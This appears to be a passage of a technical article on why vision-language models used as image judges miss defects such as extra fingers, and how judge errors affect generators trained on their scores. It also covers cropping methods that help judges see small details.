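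Further training on written-out solutions raised accuracy on the images to 92.7%, though it changed only the language model, not the vision encoder. The maths problems were in clear, readable type, so this result doesn't mean that a judge's tokens always preserve the detail of a malformed finger.

Resolution also seems unlikely to explain the results for obvious defects. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged nearly all of the defective images and GPT-5.4 flagged very few. Under the current default settings, Gemini receives about 1,120 tokens for a 1,024-pixel image and GPT-5.4 receives about 1,024, a difference far too small to explain the gap. GPT-5.4's default setting doesn't shrink a square image unless it exceeds 1,600 pixels on each side.

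The size of the defect doesn't predict the result either. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on impossible bodies than on warped or smeared parts. An extra leg 80 pixels wide and 300 pixels long, for example, covers about 30 tokens of 28 by 28 pixels, three times as many as the woman's hand. If a shortage of tokens were the main problem, judges should do best on defects like this.

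## Does the judge miss the defect, or see it and not mark it down?

Suppose a judge gives the six-fingered woman full marks for visual quality, although the instruction asked about malformed parts. Three different failures could produce that score:

- *Lost detail*: the visual tokens don't contain the extra finger, so no later step can recover it.
- *Unused detail*: the tokens contain it, but the language model answers as if the hand were normal.
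- *Unpenalised defect*: the model detects the extra finger, and may even mention it, but the score stays the same.

Missing a defect and seeing it without marking it down need different fixes. Higher resolution or a better encoder may recover lost detail, but neither will help if the grading rule ignores fingers.

A *probe* tests whether the vision encoder has lost the detail. Researchers run images with and without the defect through the encoder, train a simple classifier on the resulting vectors, and test it on new images. If the classifier can tell the two groups apart, the vectors contain the information, and if the model still answers wrongly, the detail is unused. The evidence that a judge saw a defect but didn't penalise it is a written justification that names the defect, alongside a score that doesn't reflect it.

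### Images that an encoder confuses

The vision encoder in many open models is CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for images that CLIP confuses. The researchers picked pairs that CLIP represented almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images alone, represented differently (below 0.6). They then wrote simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

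The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points below people.

The researchers directly tested whether ten versions of CLIP and similar encoders could match two images with two short descriptions. The table gives the share of pairs matched correctly.

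| What differs between the images | OpenAI's CLIP, 224-pixel input | Best of the ten encoders |
|---|---|---|
| State or condition | 20% | 73% |
| Colour and appearance | 53% | 67% |
| Viewpoint | 13% | 53% |
| Physical structure | 20% | 47% |
| Count | 20% | 40% |
| Position and relations | 13% | 33% |
| Presence of a feature | 13% | 27% |
| Orientation | 13% | 27% |
| Text | 7% | 27% |

Each row has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes a row's score by almost 7 percentage points. Still, the weak rows include most of the defects that judges miss. Larger inputs didn't help much. The average for OpenAI's CLIP rose from 19.3% to 20.0% when the input grew from 224 to 336 pixels, and the average for SigLIP, a later encoder, fell slightly at its larger size.

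The encoders' weaknesses also showed up in the full models. For LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, the correlation between the encoder's and the model's scores across the nine rows was above 0.7. Retraining LLaVA with a mixture of CLIP and DINOv2 features gave stronger evidence that the encoder was responsible. As the share of DINOv2 rose to 75%, the model answered questions about visual details better but followed instructions worse.

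A low score on this matching test doesn't prove that the detail is lost, because the test uses only what the encoder has learned to connect with words, while a probe can use anything in the vectors. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) studied three CLIP-based models and found that CLIP's features give the language model semantic information it can read directly, despite the encoder's known limits. The paper suggests that a strong language model can make up for some weaknesses in the features.

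### When the encoder does better than the whole model

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen et al., 2025) compared open models with their own encoders on six visual tasks. In one, the model sees a marked point in one image and has to choose the corresponding point from four in another. A direct readout skips the language model and takes the answer from the encoder's vectors, for instance by choosing the point whose vector is most similar. The full models did much worse than this readout and often scored near chance.

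Fu and colleagues tested three explanations:

1. The information might degrade on its way through the model. Probes at every layer, however, were about as accurate as the encoder itself.
2. The question might be badly worded. They tuned a few extra input vectors to find a better prompt automatically, which helped a little, but the gains soon levelled off.
3. The language model might not use the information. When they trained the encoder, the connecting layer and the language model separately, training the language model closed most of the gap that any of the three could close.

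Fu and colleagues found that the models' multiple-choice answers also resembled those of models given no image. Some of the answers therefore probably came from the language model's biases.

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to training that mainly teaches models to turn visual information into words. A model can then reason about things that have a name, but has trouble with visual details that don't. This could explain some missed defects, because there is a common word for a hand but not for two fingers that merge at the second joint. But neither study tested malformed images, and matching points is a different task from finding an extra finger.

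### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

*Vision Language Models are Biased* tests something closer to the six-fingered hand. The researchers altered images of familiar things and asked models to count the parts. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash draw animals from the side and then add a leg to each. After discarding poor results by hand, they had 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also changed the logos of two shoe brands and three car brands, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth ring to Audi's, and put the altered logos on shoes and cars.

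The team generated the other images with code. They added or removed a star or stripe on flags and a row or column on game boards, and replaced or removed one chess piece. They also altered optical illusions so the well-known answer was wrong, and drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern. The full set had 1,392 images, counting three sizes of each.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" On 66 unaltered images, all five recognised the subject and gave the right number every time. The table shows their average results on the benchmark.

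| Subject | Correct answers | Answers that fit the familiar version |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |

The average accuracy over the seven subjects is 17%, or about 11% without the illusions. The illusions raise the average because half of them were in their original form, and the models got 78% of those right, compared with 24% of the altered ones.

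In a test with 78 participants, those who saw each picture for two seconds counted the legs correctly on 94% of the altered animals. Even those who saw it for only 0.2 seconds were right half the time.

The researchers also asked yes/no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Every model answered correctly for all the original images, but accuracy on the altered ones averaged 25%. If "no" counts as flagging a defect, the models had 100% specificity and an average recall of 25%, much like the cautious judges in Zhang and colleagues' test.

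The models did no better when they saw the original animal next to the altered one. Asked whether both had the same number of legs, they correctly answered "no" only 12% of the time. This suggests that pairwise comparison can fail even when two images differ only in a defect that people notice immediately.

### Does asking the model to check again help?

The team tried several changes to the question and the image. The next table gives the average accuracy of the same five models after each change.

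| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17.1% |
| Instruction to ignore prior knowledge and use only the image | 18.9% |
| Follow-up request to double-check the answer | 19.8% |
| Name of the subject written above the image | 12.6% |
| Background removed | 38.1% |

Asking the models to check again barely helped. Telling them to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy on the animals only from 2.1% to 2.8%.

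Naming the subject in the question also lowered accuracy. When "this Sudoku puzzle" replaced "this puzzle", with similar changes for the other subjects, the average accuracy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini fell from 18.4% to 13.7%. Judges normally receive the generator's prompt along with the image, so a judge that reads "a dog in a park" before it looks at a dog with five legs may be at the same disadvantage.

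Removing the background more than doubled accuracy, perhaps because the background helps the model recognise the subject and recall the usual number. For the animals, this meant cropping the picture to the legs, which also left the model less to search.

Examples helped GPT-4.1 much more than o4-mini. The researchers showed each model a normal animal and an altered one, both correctly labeled, before asking about a new animal. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 25.3%, and o4-mini's from 0.2% to 1.8%. With firmer labels and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs, GPT-4.1 reached 60.8% and o4-mini only 8.3%. In that condition, o4-mini gave the usual number 13% of the time, down from 97%, but most of its answers were now other wrong numbers, so overcoming the prior wasn't enough to make it count correctly.

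Newer models did somewhat better in the same study. GPT-5 averaged 30.7%, mostly because it counted 84.7% of the chess pieces correctly, but it got only 4.8% of the animals right. Grok-4 averaged 17.7%. Both models are now more than a year old. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with altered illusions, where many models kept their answer after the image had changed enough to reverse the correct one. It lists possible causes, including low resolution, poorly separated visual features and a dominant language prior. So an unchanged answer alone doesn't show whether the model lost the detail or had it and didn't use it.

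### Was the fifth leg in the tokens?

To find out, *Vision Language Models are Biased* probed LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model that combines the SigLIP encoder with a language model of half a billion parameters. The study generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, trained classifiers on most of them, and tested the classifiers on 696. For comparison, it did the same with plain drawings of four or five rectangles.

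| Where the researchers measured | Animals, four or five legs | Rectangles, four or five |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the vision encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| After conversion into the language model's format | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Last layer of the language model | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The number of legs could still be read from the language model's last layer, but the model's answers were no better than guesses. It almost always answered four, the usual number. The model didn't use detail it already had, which explains why additional pixels made so little difference.

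There are two reasons for caution. The procedure makes a five-legged animal by editing a four-legged one, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise traces of editing. The classifier also trained on about 5,600 examples of exactly this distinction, whereas the model answered without such training.

The rectangles also complicate the explanation that memorised knowledge overrides the image. Drawings have no expected number of rectangles, yet the model got only 65.5% of them right while the probe was almost perfect. Memorised knowledge probably explains part of the gap on the animals, and a general weakness at counting from the tokens probably explains the rest. The behaviour of o4-mini after the hint also suggests this.

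Some models trained to point at objects before counting them did far better. Molmo-72B counted the animals' legs correctly 48.9% of the time overall, and 90.1% of the time when it marked each leg. So for these pictures, the encoder of at least one judge-sized model preserves enough detail to count an extra leg.

Attention maps give weaker evidence of the same kind. Attention weights determine how much each token contributes when the model computes the next word. For an Audi logo with five rings, Qwen2.5-VL-7B placed high weights on all five but answered "4". *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) found that the deeper layers in several model families attended to the right region even when the answer was wrong. Masking the image to highlight those regions raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL without any training. But high attention to a hand doesn't show that the model has registered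 the number of fingers.

Text readers that silently correct a broken COFFEE may also be leaving detail in the tokens unused.

### Judges of written answers

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models from 2024 as judges of written answers, with images serving only as evidence. Each judge received an image, a question about it and two answers, and had to pick the better answer. The benchmark has 1,250 answer pairs.

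The judges made more mistakes about what was in the image than about reasoning. Error rates were above 67% when the answers differed on whether an object was present or what it was, compared with an average of 41.8% for pairs that required reasoning. Larger models made fewer mistakes, and improved more on perception than on reasoning.

The size of this difference depends on how the team chose the pairs. They kept a perception pair only if four small models had all misjudged it, and applied no such filter to the reasoning pairs. This is why the error rates for perception can exceed the 50% expected from guessing. On pairs drawn at random, the Gemini models were right more than 95% of the time. The benchmark therefore shows that larger models also fail on some hard perception cases, but not that perception is generally harder for judges than reasoning. It also doesn't show whether the judges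 lost the relevant detail or had it and didn't use it.

### When the score ignores a defect the model has found

It is easiest to identify a defect that the judge noticed but didn't mark down when the judge writes its justification before the score, because the justification can then affect the score. If the justification mentions six fingers and the judge still gives 10 out of 10, the judge failed to turn the observation into a lower grade. A justification written after the score can't have influenced it and may only be a plausible defence of the number.

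The judges that Khan and colleagues tested return such justifications, so the comparison can be made on their minimal pairs. It requires reading the justification for the image without the defect too, because a judge that criticizes the hands in every picture will also criticize the defective ones, which is little evidence that it detected anything.

A justification that doesn't mention the defect doesn't prove that the judge missed it. The cautious models in Zhang and colleagues' test showed that a judge can recognise a defect without reporting it. A judge told to explain its grade briefly may also leave out things that it would report if asked.

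### Diagnosing one six-fingered hand

When a judge fails to mark down a six-fingered hand, the developer can first have an image editor redraw the hand with five fingers and leave the rest of the image unchanged. The judge should then score both versions several times, because scores vary between runs. If the judge mentions the extra finger only for the six-fingered version but the scores are the same, it is seeing the defect and not marking it down.

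If the justification doesn't mention the finger, the next step is to ask a separate, neutral question about each version, such as "How many fingers are visible on the hand holding the cup?", without including the original prompt. If the model answers six for one version and five for the other, the information reached the language model but the grading instruction didn't bring it out. If it answers five both times, the detail may be lost or unused, and only a probe can distinguish the two.

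The probe needs hundreds of other hands, some with five fingers and some with six. An editor should redraw both groups so that the probe can't rely on editing traces. The probe should also use only the tokens that cover the hand. In the 1,024-pixel example, these are about ten of 1,369 tokens, so averaging over the whole image would nearly erase their signal.

| Justification names the extra finger | Fingers counted, six- and five-fingered version | Probe on other hands | Likely failure |
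|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, and the score is unchanged | Not needed | Not needed | Unpenalised defect |
| No | Six and five | Not needed | Unused detail that a direct question recovers |
| No | Five and five | Tells them apart | Unused detail |
| No | Five and five | No better than guessing | Probably lost detail |

The last row includes "probably" because a more powerful classifier might still find the finger. More than one failure can also affect the same image, so a judge that learns to count the fingers correctly may still give the hand 10 out of 10.

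Outside developers can't run a probe on a commercial model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 because they have no access to its vectors. They could instead replace the fingers with five or six plain bars of the same width and spacing, in the same place, and ask the model how many bars there are. If it counts the bars correctly but says "five" for both hands, lost detail is unlikely to be the cause. If it also miscounts the bars, the cause could be either lost detail or poor counting, and the developers could next try a larger crop of the hand.

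## What happens to a generator trained on such scores?

A judge that overlooks a six-fingered hand on a benchmark makes one generator's average slightly too high, but if the same judge supplies the reward in training, its mistakes can change the images the generator produces.

### One round of training

Many recent methods use a procedure called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, describe how it works for the generator FLUX.1:

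1. The generator produces several images for one prompt, eight in their experiments.
2. The judge scores each image.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group and calculates the image's *advantage*.
4. It adjusts the generator so that images with a positive advantage become more likely and images with a negative one less likely.

The advantage is

(score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

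The last step needs a probability for each image. FLUX.1 normally turns the same random noise into the same picture every time. Flow-GRPO adds a little randomness along the way, which gives every intermediate stage a probability that the algorithm can raise or lower. It also limits the size of each update and penalizes the generator for drifting too far from its original version.

Dividing by the standard deviation lets a negligible difference in scores affect the generator as much as a large one. If four of the eight images score 9 and four score 5, their advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages are the same if four score 3.01 and four score 3.00. If the judge gives all eight images the same score, the generator learns nothing from the group.

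Wang, Li and colleagues attribute some visible damage to these inflated differences. When they trained FLUX.1 on UnifiedReward, a vision-language model fine-tuned to score images, the scores rose steadily while the images grew unnaturally dark. Training on the preference score HPSv2 produced oversaturated colours. The HPSv2-trained generator still scored higher than the original on three measures not used in training (ImageReward, PickScore and an aesthetic score), so these measures did not reveal the problem.

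Their remedy is to have a judge compare every pair of images in the group and to use each image's share of wins as its reward. The images kept FLUX.1's original look, and the score for following prompts rose to 69.5 out of 100, compared with 63.6 after training on UnifiedReward. But a judge that overlooks malformed fingers will also overlook them when it compares two images, and the evaluation didn't count malformed parts.

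### How a defect can spread

A simple illustrative model, with invented numbers, shows how much the judge's detection rate matters. Suppose 10% of a generator's images contain a defect, so the odds of a defect are 1 to 9. Whenever the judge detects the defect, it takes 1 point off the reward. The defect may also travel with something the judge likes. Elaborate scenes with many people, for example, may look impressive but contain more hands that can go wrong. Suppose this adds a bonus of 0.3 to the average reward of defective images. At each training step,

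new odds = old odds × exp(bonus − detection rate × penalty).

The table shows the result after 20 steps.

| Share of defects the judge detects | Odds multiplied at each step by | Defective images after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.35 | 98% |
| 20% | 1.11 | 45% |
| 30% | 1.00 | 10% |
| 40% | 0.90 | 1.5% |
| 80% | 0.61 | almost none |

At a detection rate of 30%, the expected penalty cancels the bonus. Defects spread below that rate and disappear above it. With no bonus and no detection, they stay at 10%, so a judge that misses defects doesn't make them more common by itself. Something must also reward them.

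False alarms also matter because they lower the reward of images without defects. Using recall + specificity − 1 in place of the detection rate accounts for them. With Zhang and colleagues' figures for obvious defects, the share of images with defects would grow to 95% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, but fall to well below 1% with either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. Specificity is probably lower on generated images, though.

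In the model, the judge also has the same chance of detecting every defect, which is optimistic. Suppose instead that the judge always detects four fifths of the defects, such as extra legs, and never detects the rest, such as fused fingers. Its average detection rate is still 80%. The extra legs disappear, but fused fingers get the bonus and are never penalized, so after 20 steps they appear in 90% of the images. Without the bonus, they would stay at about 2%. A judge with good average recall on a benchmark can therefore still be an unsafe reward.

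Real training is less extreme, partly because the algorithm discourages large changes to the generator. Dividing by the standard deviation also means that the size of the penalty matters only relative to the other differences within the group.

### Distorted objects under four rewards

Hong and colleagues studied what different rewards do to Janus-Pro by training it for about 3,000 steps in four settings:

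- HPS, a model of human preferences
- Grounding DINO, an object detector
- ORM, the fine-tuned vision-language model that checks whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Each reward mainly improved the measures most closely related to it. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the score for that reward but lowered the scores for human preference, aesthetics and general quality. The pictures became simpler, with the requested objects in the centre. Training on HPS did the opposite, producing vivid, oversaturated images that matched the prompt less well, and its scores started to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Combining HPS with the detector made training steadier, but the colours still looked unrealistic.

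The generator produced malformed objects in all four settings. The published examples include bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues conclude that none of the rewards reliably enforces correct structure.

The examples don't show whether training made such defects more common, because the study doesn't count them before and after. The best indication is EvalAlign, a benchmark on which a vision-language model scores how faithful an image is to reality. The smaller, 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro scored 0.764 before training and between 0.756 and 0.784 after training with existing rewards. The score from the team's own defect detector didn't rise meaningfully either. These results suggest that the defects persisted rather than spread, much as they do in the illustrative model with no bonus and no detection.

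### Which rewards prefer the defective image?

To test the rewards directly, Hong and colleagues collected the 202 pairs of well-formed and malformed images on which ORM often tied. The table shows results for all nine measures, with a tie again counting as half a point.

| Measure | Sound image scored higher | Tie | Defective image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |
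| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

These measures make different kinds of errors, which accuracy alone doesn't show. When UnifiedReward gave the two images different scores, it favoured the one without the defect 78% of the time, almost as often as ArtifactReward (81%). Its main weakness is that it tied on 46% of the pairs. HPS never tied, but it gave the defective image the higher score almost half the time. This difference is important in training because a tie lets other differences between the images decide which is favoured, whereas a wrong order rewards the defective image.

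Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, a model of technical image quality, scored the defective image higher more often than chance would explain. The images in a pair share a prompt but can differ in many other ways, so some other feature of the defective images probably raised their scores. The illustrative model assumes this kind of bonus. In one published example, with the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the well-formed image 0.227 and the malformed one 0.290, and ORM gave them 0.60 and 1.0.

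For ArtifactReward, their own measure, the team gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a yes/no question about unrealistic artifacts. They used a program to improve the question's wording automatically, without retraining the model. The program collected images the model misjudged with the current question, had a language model explain the errors and rewrite the question, kept the versions that gave the correct answers the highest probability, and repeated the process. The first version asked only whether any artifacts in the image looked unrealistic. The final one lists irregular lighting, object placement, blending errors and other anomalies, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles, but it doesn't mention hands or limbs.

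It's unclear how much of the 0.80 accuracy would carry over to new images. The tuning used "approximately 200 samples" of sound and defective images, and the test used 202 pairs. Hong and colleagues don't say whether these are the same images, and their description of the tuning procedure mentions only a training set. If the two sets overlap, the program chose the question partly because it did well on the test images, and 0.80 is too high. The inflation may be modest, since a few sentences can't store the details of hundreds of images. The original question's accuracy would help settle this, but Hong and colleagues don't report it.

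### Did the extra reward make the images more realistic?

Hong and colleagues then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added to each setting, and also to the four rewards of T2I-R1. They tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, such as a request for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. The table gives the realism scores for both sizes of Janus-Pro.

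| Training reward | 1B, reward alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, reward alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

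ArtifactReward raised realism in every case, by 0.05 to 0.19. It usually lowered the aesthetic score, probably because the colours became less vivid.

But on the smaller generator, realism also rose under every reward that the study describes as flawed. On the larger generator, realism fell under HPS and the detector but rose under the other three. A weak generator may gain so much from almost any training that its images look more realistic overall even though malformed objects remain, or the scorer may miss them. WISE's scores come from GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, so one vision-language model is grading the effects of another.

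ArtifactReward also generally improved scores on other benchmarks, but the size of the gain varied. On EvalAlign, it raised the smaller generator's scores from 0.756–0.784 to 0.876–0.930. On a benchmark with two fine-tuned judges, most gains in perceived quality were about 0.01 or less, and the larger generator trained on HPS and the detector did slightly worse. The EvalAlign table for the larger generator probably contains a copying error, because the results for the detector alone and for the detector with HPS are identical to four decimal places, both with and without ArtifactReward.

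All of these benchmarks use models as graders, and the study has no human ratings of the trained generators. The gains in realism are consistent enough to suggest that asking about artifacts helps, but they don't measure how many malformed objects disappeared.

### Training on pairs that differ only in anatomy

The alternative to a better judge is training data in which the defect is the only important difference. Li, Shi and colleagues, whose work on human anatomy appeared in May 2026, built such data in four steps:

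1. They extracted the pose from a picture of a person and had FLUX.1 generate a new image with that pose.
2. Annotators removed images with implausible anatomy.
3. The team damaged each remaining image, either by repainting one body part with an instruction to introduce an error or by altering the pose skeleton and regenerating the image.
4. Eleven annotators checked that the damage was clearly visible and that the rest of the image had hardly changed.

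Of roughly 25,000 candidate pairs, 10,652 passed. Structural similarity between the two images in a pair, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.98 outside the damaged area and 0.53 inside it.

The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses finished pairs of images, so it doesn't need a judge to score new ones. It makes the generator more likely to produce the preferred image in each pair than the other one. In the illustrative model, these pairs allow almost no bonus, because the undamaged and damaged images share the same scene, lighting and clothes. People have checked every pair, so few defects go undetected.

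Li, Shi and colleagues compared several ways of making the pairs, keeping the prompts, number of pairs and training method the same. The next table shows the share of images in which Gemini 3 Pro found an anatomical error.

| Training pairs | FLUX.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 41.7% | 87.3% |
| Two generated images, ranked by a reward score | 41.5% | 82.3% |
| Highest- and lowest-scoring images from a larger set | 37.1% | 80.4% |
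| Real photograph and damaged copy | 35.6% | 78.3% |
| Checked generated image and damaged copy | 29.3% | 77.5% |

Training FLUX.1 on ordinary image pairs ranked by a reward score had almost no effect on the anatomy in its images, which would be expected if the ranking depended mostly on things other than anatomy. Photographs worked less well as training data than generated images. Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that training data works better when it resembles the generator's own output.

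However, standard DPO on these pairs lowered FLUX.1's score on HPSv3, a newer version of the preference score, from 10.31 to 9.68. The team therefore gave the damaged area 11 times the weight of the rest of the image. Because standard DPO always rewards a stronger preference, they also set a target for how strongly the generator should prefer the undamaged image. With both changes, the error rate was 28.9% and the HPSv3 score recovered to 10.36.

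Human raters confirmed the improvement, finding errors in 45.2% of FLUX.1's images before training and 26.8% after. For SDXL, the rate fell from 97.5% to 85.7%, so most of its images still had errors. On 1,250 prompts from an independent collection, which includes scenes of dance and acrobatics, the error rate Gemini 3 Pro measured for FLUX.1 fell from 22.3% to 17.6%, a smaller relative improvement than on the team's own prompts.

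The trained generators still sometimes drew a well-formed hand making the wrong gesture, for instance when the prompt asked for a person counting to five. If the original generator badly distorted a body part, training usually made it better but not correct.

### Counting defects before and after training

Published counts of defects before and after training on an ordinary vision-language judge are hard to find. The closest comparison is in *Diagnose-to-Generate* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which trained one version of FLUX.1 with Flow-GRPO, using one score for the whole image, and another with its own method, which also uses the location of each defect. HumanRefiner, a separate detector of malformed people, measured how many images were free of anomalies. Fifteen experts also compared images from each version with the original generator's, with three votes per pair. The last column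 gives FID, which measures how far generated images are from real photographs (lower is better).

| Version of FLUX.1 | Images free of anomalies | Preferred by people | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.2% | 50% (reference) | 18.42 |
| Flow-GRPO, one score per image | 44.5% | 42.1% | 24.50 |
| DPO adapted to use defect locations | 60.5% | 58.3% | 20.27 |
| Repainting of masked areas | 68.2% | 62.5% | 21.64 |
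| Reward with defect locations | 74.8% | 82.5% | 18.35 |

Training on one score per image hardly reduced the defects, and people preferred the original images. Again, the defects seem to have persisted rather than spread. The main text doesn't specify which reward this version used, so the result may not apply to a vision-language judge.

Li, Gao and colleagues argue that a single score gives too little information even when it reflects a defect. If an image with an extra finger gets a low score, training makes the whole image less likely, including the face, the lighting and the background. In their examples, this sometimes improved the malformed part but also changed the rest of the picture.

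Their method uses a vision-language model trained to draw boxes around malformed parts. The reward at each position is a quality score for the whole image, minus a penalty if the position is near a box. The algorithm compares the four images in each group position by position. This works only if the same position shows the same thing in all four, so the images share the early stages of generation, when the layout forms, and randomness is added only later. Corresponding areas moved by an average of 1.8 pixels between images, compared with more than 15 when randomness was present throughout. Without the shared early stages, the score on the team's own measure of structural quality fell from 85.6 to 70.3.

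The box-drawing model caught about 80% of the defective images in the team's tests. In the illustrative model, that detection rate would remove almost all defects, but HumanRefiner still found anomalies in 25% of the images. Part of the gap arises because the two detectors define defects differently. The generator may also keep producing the kinds of defect that the box-drawing model always misses, and 1,000 training steps may not be enough to remove the others.

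Some developers avoid relying on a single score by training a separate judge for each aspect of quality. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a generator trained on four vision-language rewards, for prompt match, aesthetics, text and naturalness. The text reward includes a model trained to detect malformed characters, because the developers found open vision-language models weak at detecting them. The text reward also penalizes visible text the prompt doesn't call for, which closes a loophole in the usual text-reading reward.

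### Defects that don't come from the judge

A reward can also reduce defects it can't detect, as the ordinary text-reading reward did with malformed letters. In the illustrative model, such defects have a negative bonus, because a broken letter that is hard to read lowers the score.

The training algorithm can also introduce defects. According to *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), Flow-GRPO improved images slowly for about 500 epochs, and then grid-like noise and random changes of style began to appear. That paper proposes a competing method, so its account may overstate Flow-GRPO's weaknesses. If the algorithm causes the grid-like noise, a better judge could only penalize it after it appears. Training the same generator on the same reward with a different algorithm would help show whether the algorithm or the judge is responsible.

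## Does letting the judge zoom, crop or use tools help?

Several research groups let vision-language models enlarge parts of an image before answering, so that small details such as fingers take up more of the model's input. This clearly helps on photographs. The few tests on generated images show smaller and less consistent gains.

### A second look at the hand

For the picture of the woman with the cup, the procedure has five steps:

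1. The judge receives the whole image and the grading instruction.
2. The judge, or a separate program, chooses a region, such as the hand holding the cup.
3. Software cuts this region out of the original file and enlarges it.
4. The language model receives the enlarged crop as extra visual tokens, usually alongside the whole image.
5. The judge gives its verdict or asks for another region.

If the software enlarges a 180-pixel-square crop to 768 pixels square, each finger grows from 15 to 64 pixels wide and spans more than two visual tokens instead of half of one. The crop adds detail only if the software had shrunk the whole image before the judge first processed it.

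Developers can crop the same parts of every image, such as hands, faces and text. They can also use the model's attention to choose where to crop, or train the model to request regions.

### Fixed crops

With fixed crops, another program finds the hands, faces and text, so the judge sees them up close without first having to detect a possible defect. HandEval works this way. In a test by Koltsov and colleagues, crops modestly improved Qwen3-VL-235B's choices among images with generated text.

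But every extra crop is another chance for a false alarm. As an invented example, suppose a judge has 50% recall and 95% specificity on whole images, and cropping raises its recall on a malformed part to 80% while specificity stays at 95% per crop. If it inspects four crops per image and its errors are independent, it flags 83% of the images with one malformed part, but also 1 − 0.95^4 = 19% of the sound ones. When 10% of the images are defective, the share of its flags that are correct falls from 53% to 33%. Developers should therefore measure specificity for the whole procedure, not for one crop.

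At Anthropic's estimated price for Claude Opus 5.5, adding four 768 by 768 pixel crops of each image would also cost about $12 per thousand images, on top of about $5 for the whole images. Cropping only hands, faces and text would leave out defects elsewhere, such as a chair leg that ends in mid-air.

### Do models look in the right place?

In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail on small details because they can't find them or because they can't make them out. They first gave each model an extra crop around the correct answer on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The table shows accuracy for answers that took up less than 0.5% of the image and for those that took up at least 5%.

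| Model | Small text, whole image | Small text, with crop | Large text, whole image | Large text, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4% | 70.0% | 50.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 75.6% | 69.2% | 71.7% |

The crop helped much more with small text, so size was part of the problem. The woman's hand takes up about 0.8% of her picture, slightly above the limit for the small group.

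They then measured where four open models attended. Some parts of an image attract attention whatever the question is, so they divided the attention under the actual question by the attention under a generic instruction, "Write a general description of the image." They then divided the result inside the box around the correct answer by the average over all boxes of the same size. This ratio was above 1 in most layers and about as high for wrong answers as for correct ones, which suggests that the models usually attended to the right place even when they couldn't read what was there.

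A model's attention map can guide cropping without any training. A program slides windows of several sizes over the map, picks the one that stands out most from its surroundings, and gives the model that region as a second image. On V*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in high-resolution photographs, this raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 42.4% to 62.3%. Accuracy reached only 47.6% without first splitting each photograph into blocks to compute the attention, because shrinking the whole photograph could erase the object. On three benchmarks with larger objects, accuracy rose by less than two percentage points.

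The extra computation took about 1.2 seconds per image on a GPU, or about 13 days for a million images. A newer GPU would be faster, but newer judges are often larger models.

The method might work less well for judges, because a benchmark question usually names its target, as in "What does the street sign say?", while a judge's question like "Does anything look malformed?" names no object. The judge's question is also similar to the generic instruction, so dividing one attention map by the other may leave little signal. A developer could ask about each hand and face separately, but that again requires a fixed list of parts.

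### Models that call a zoom tool

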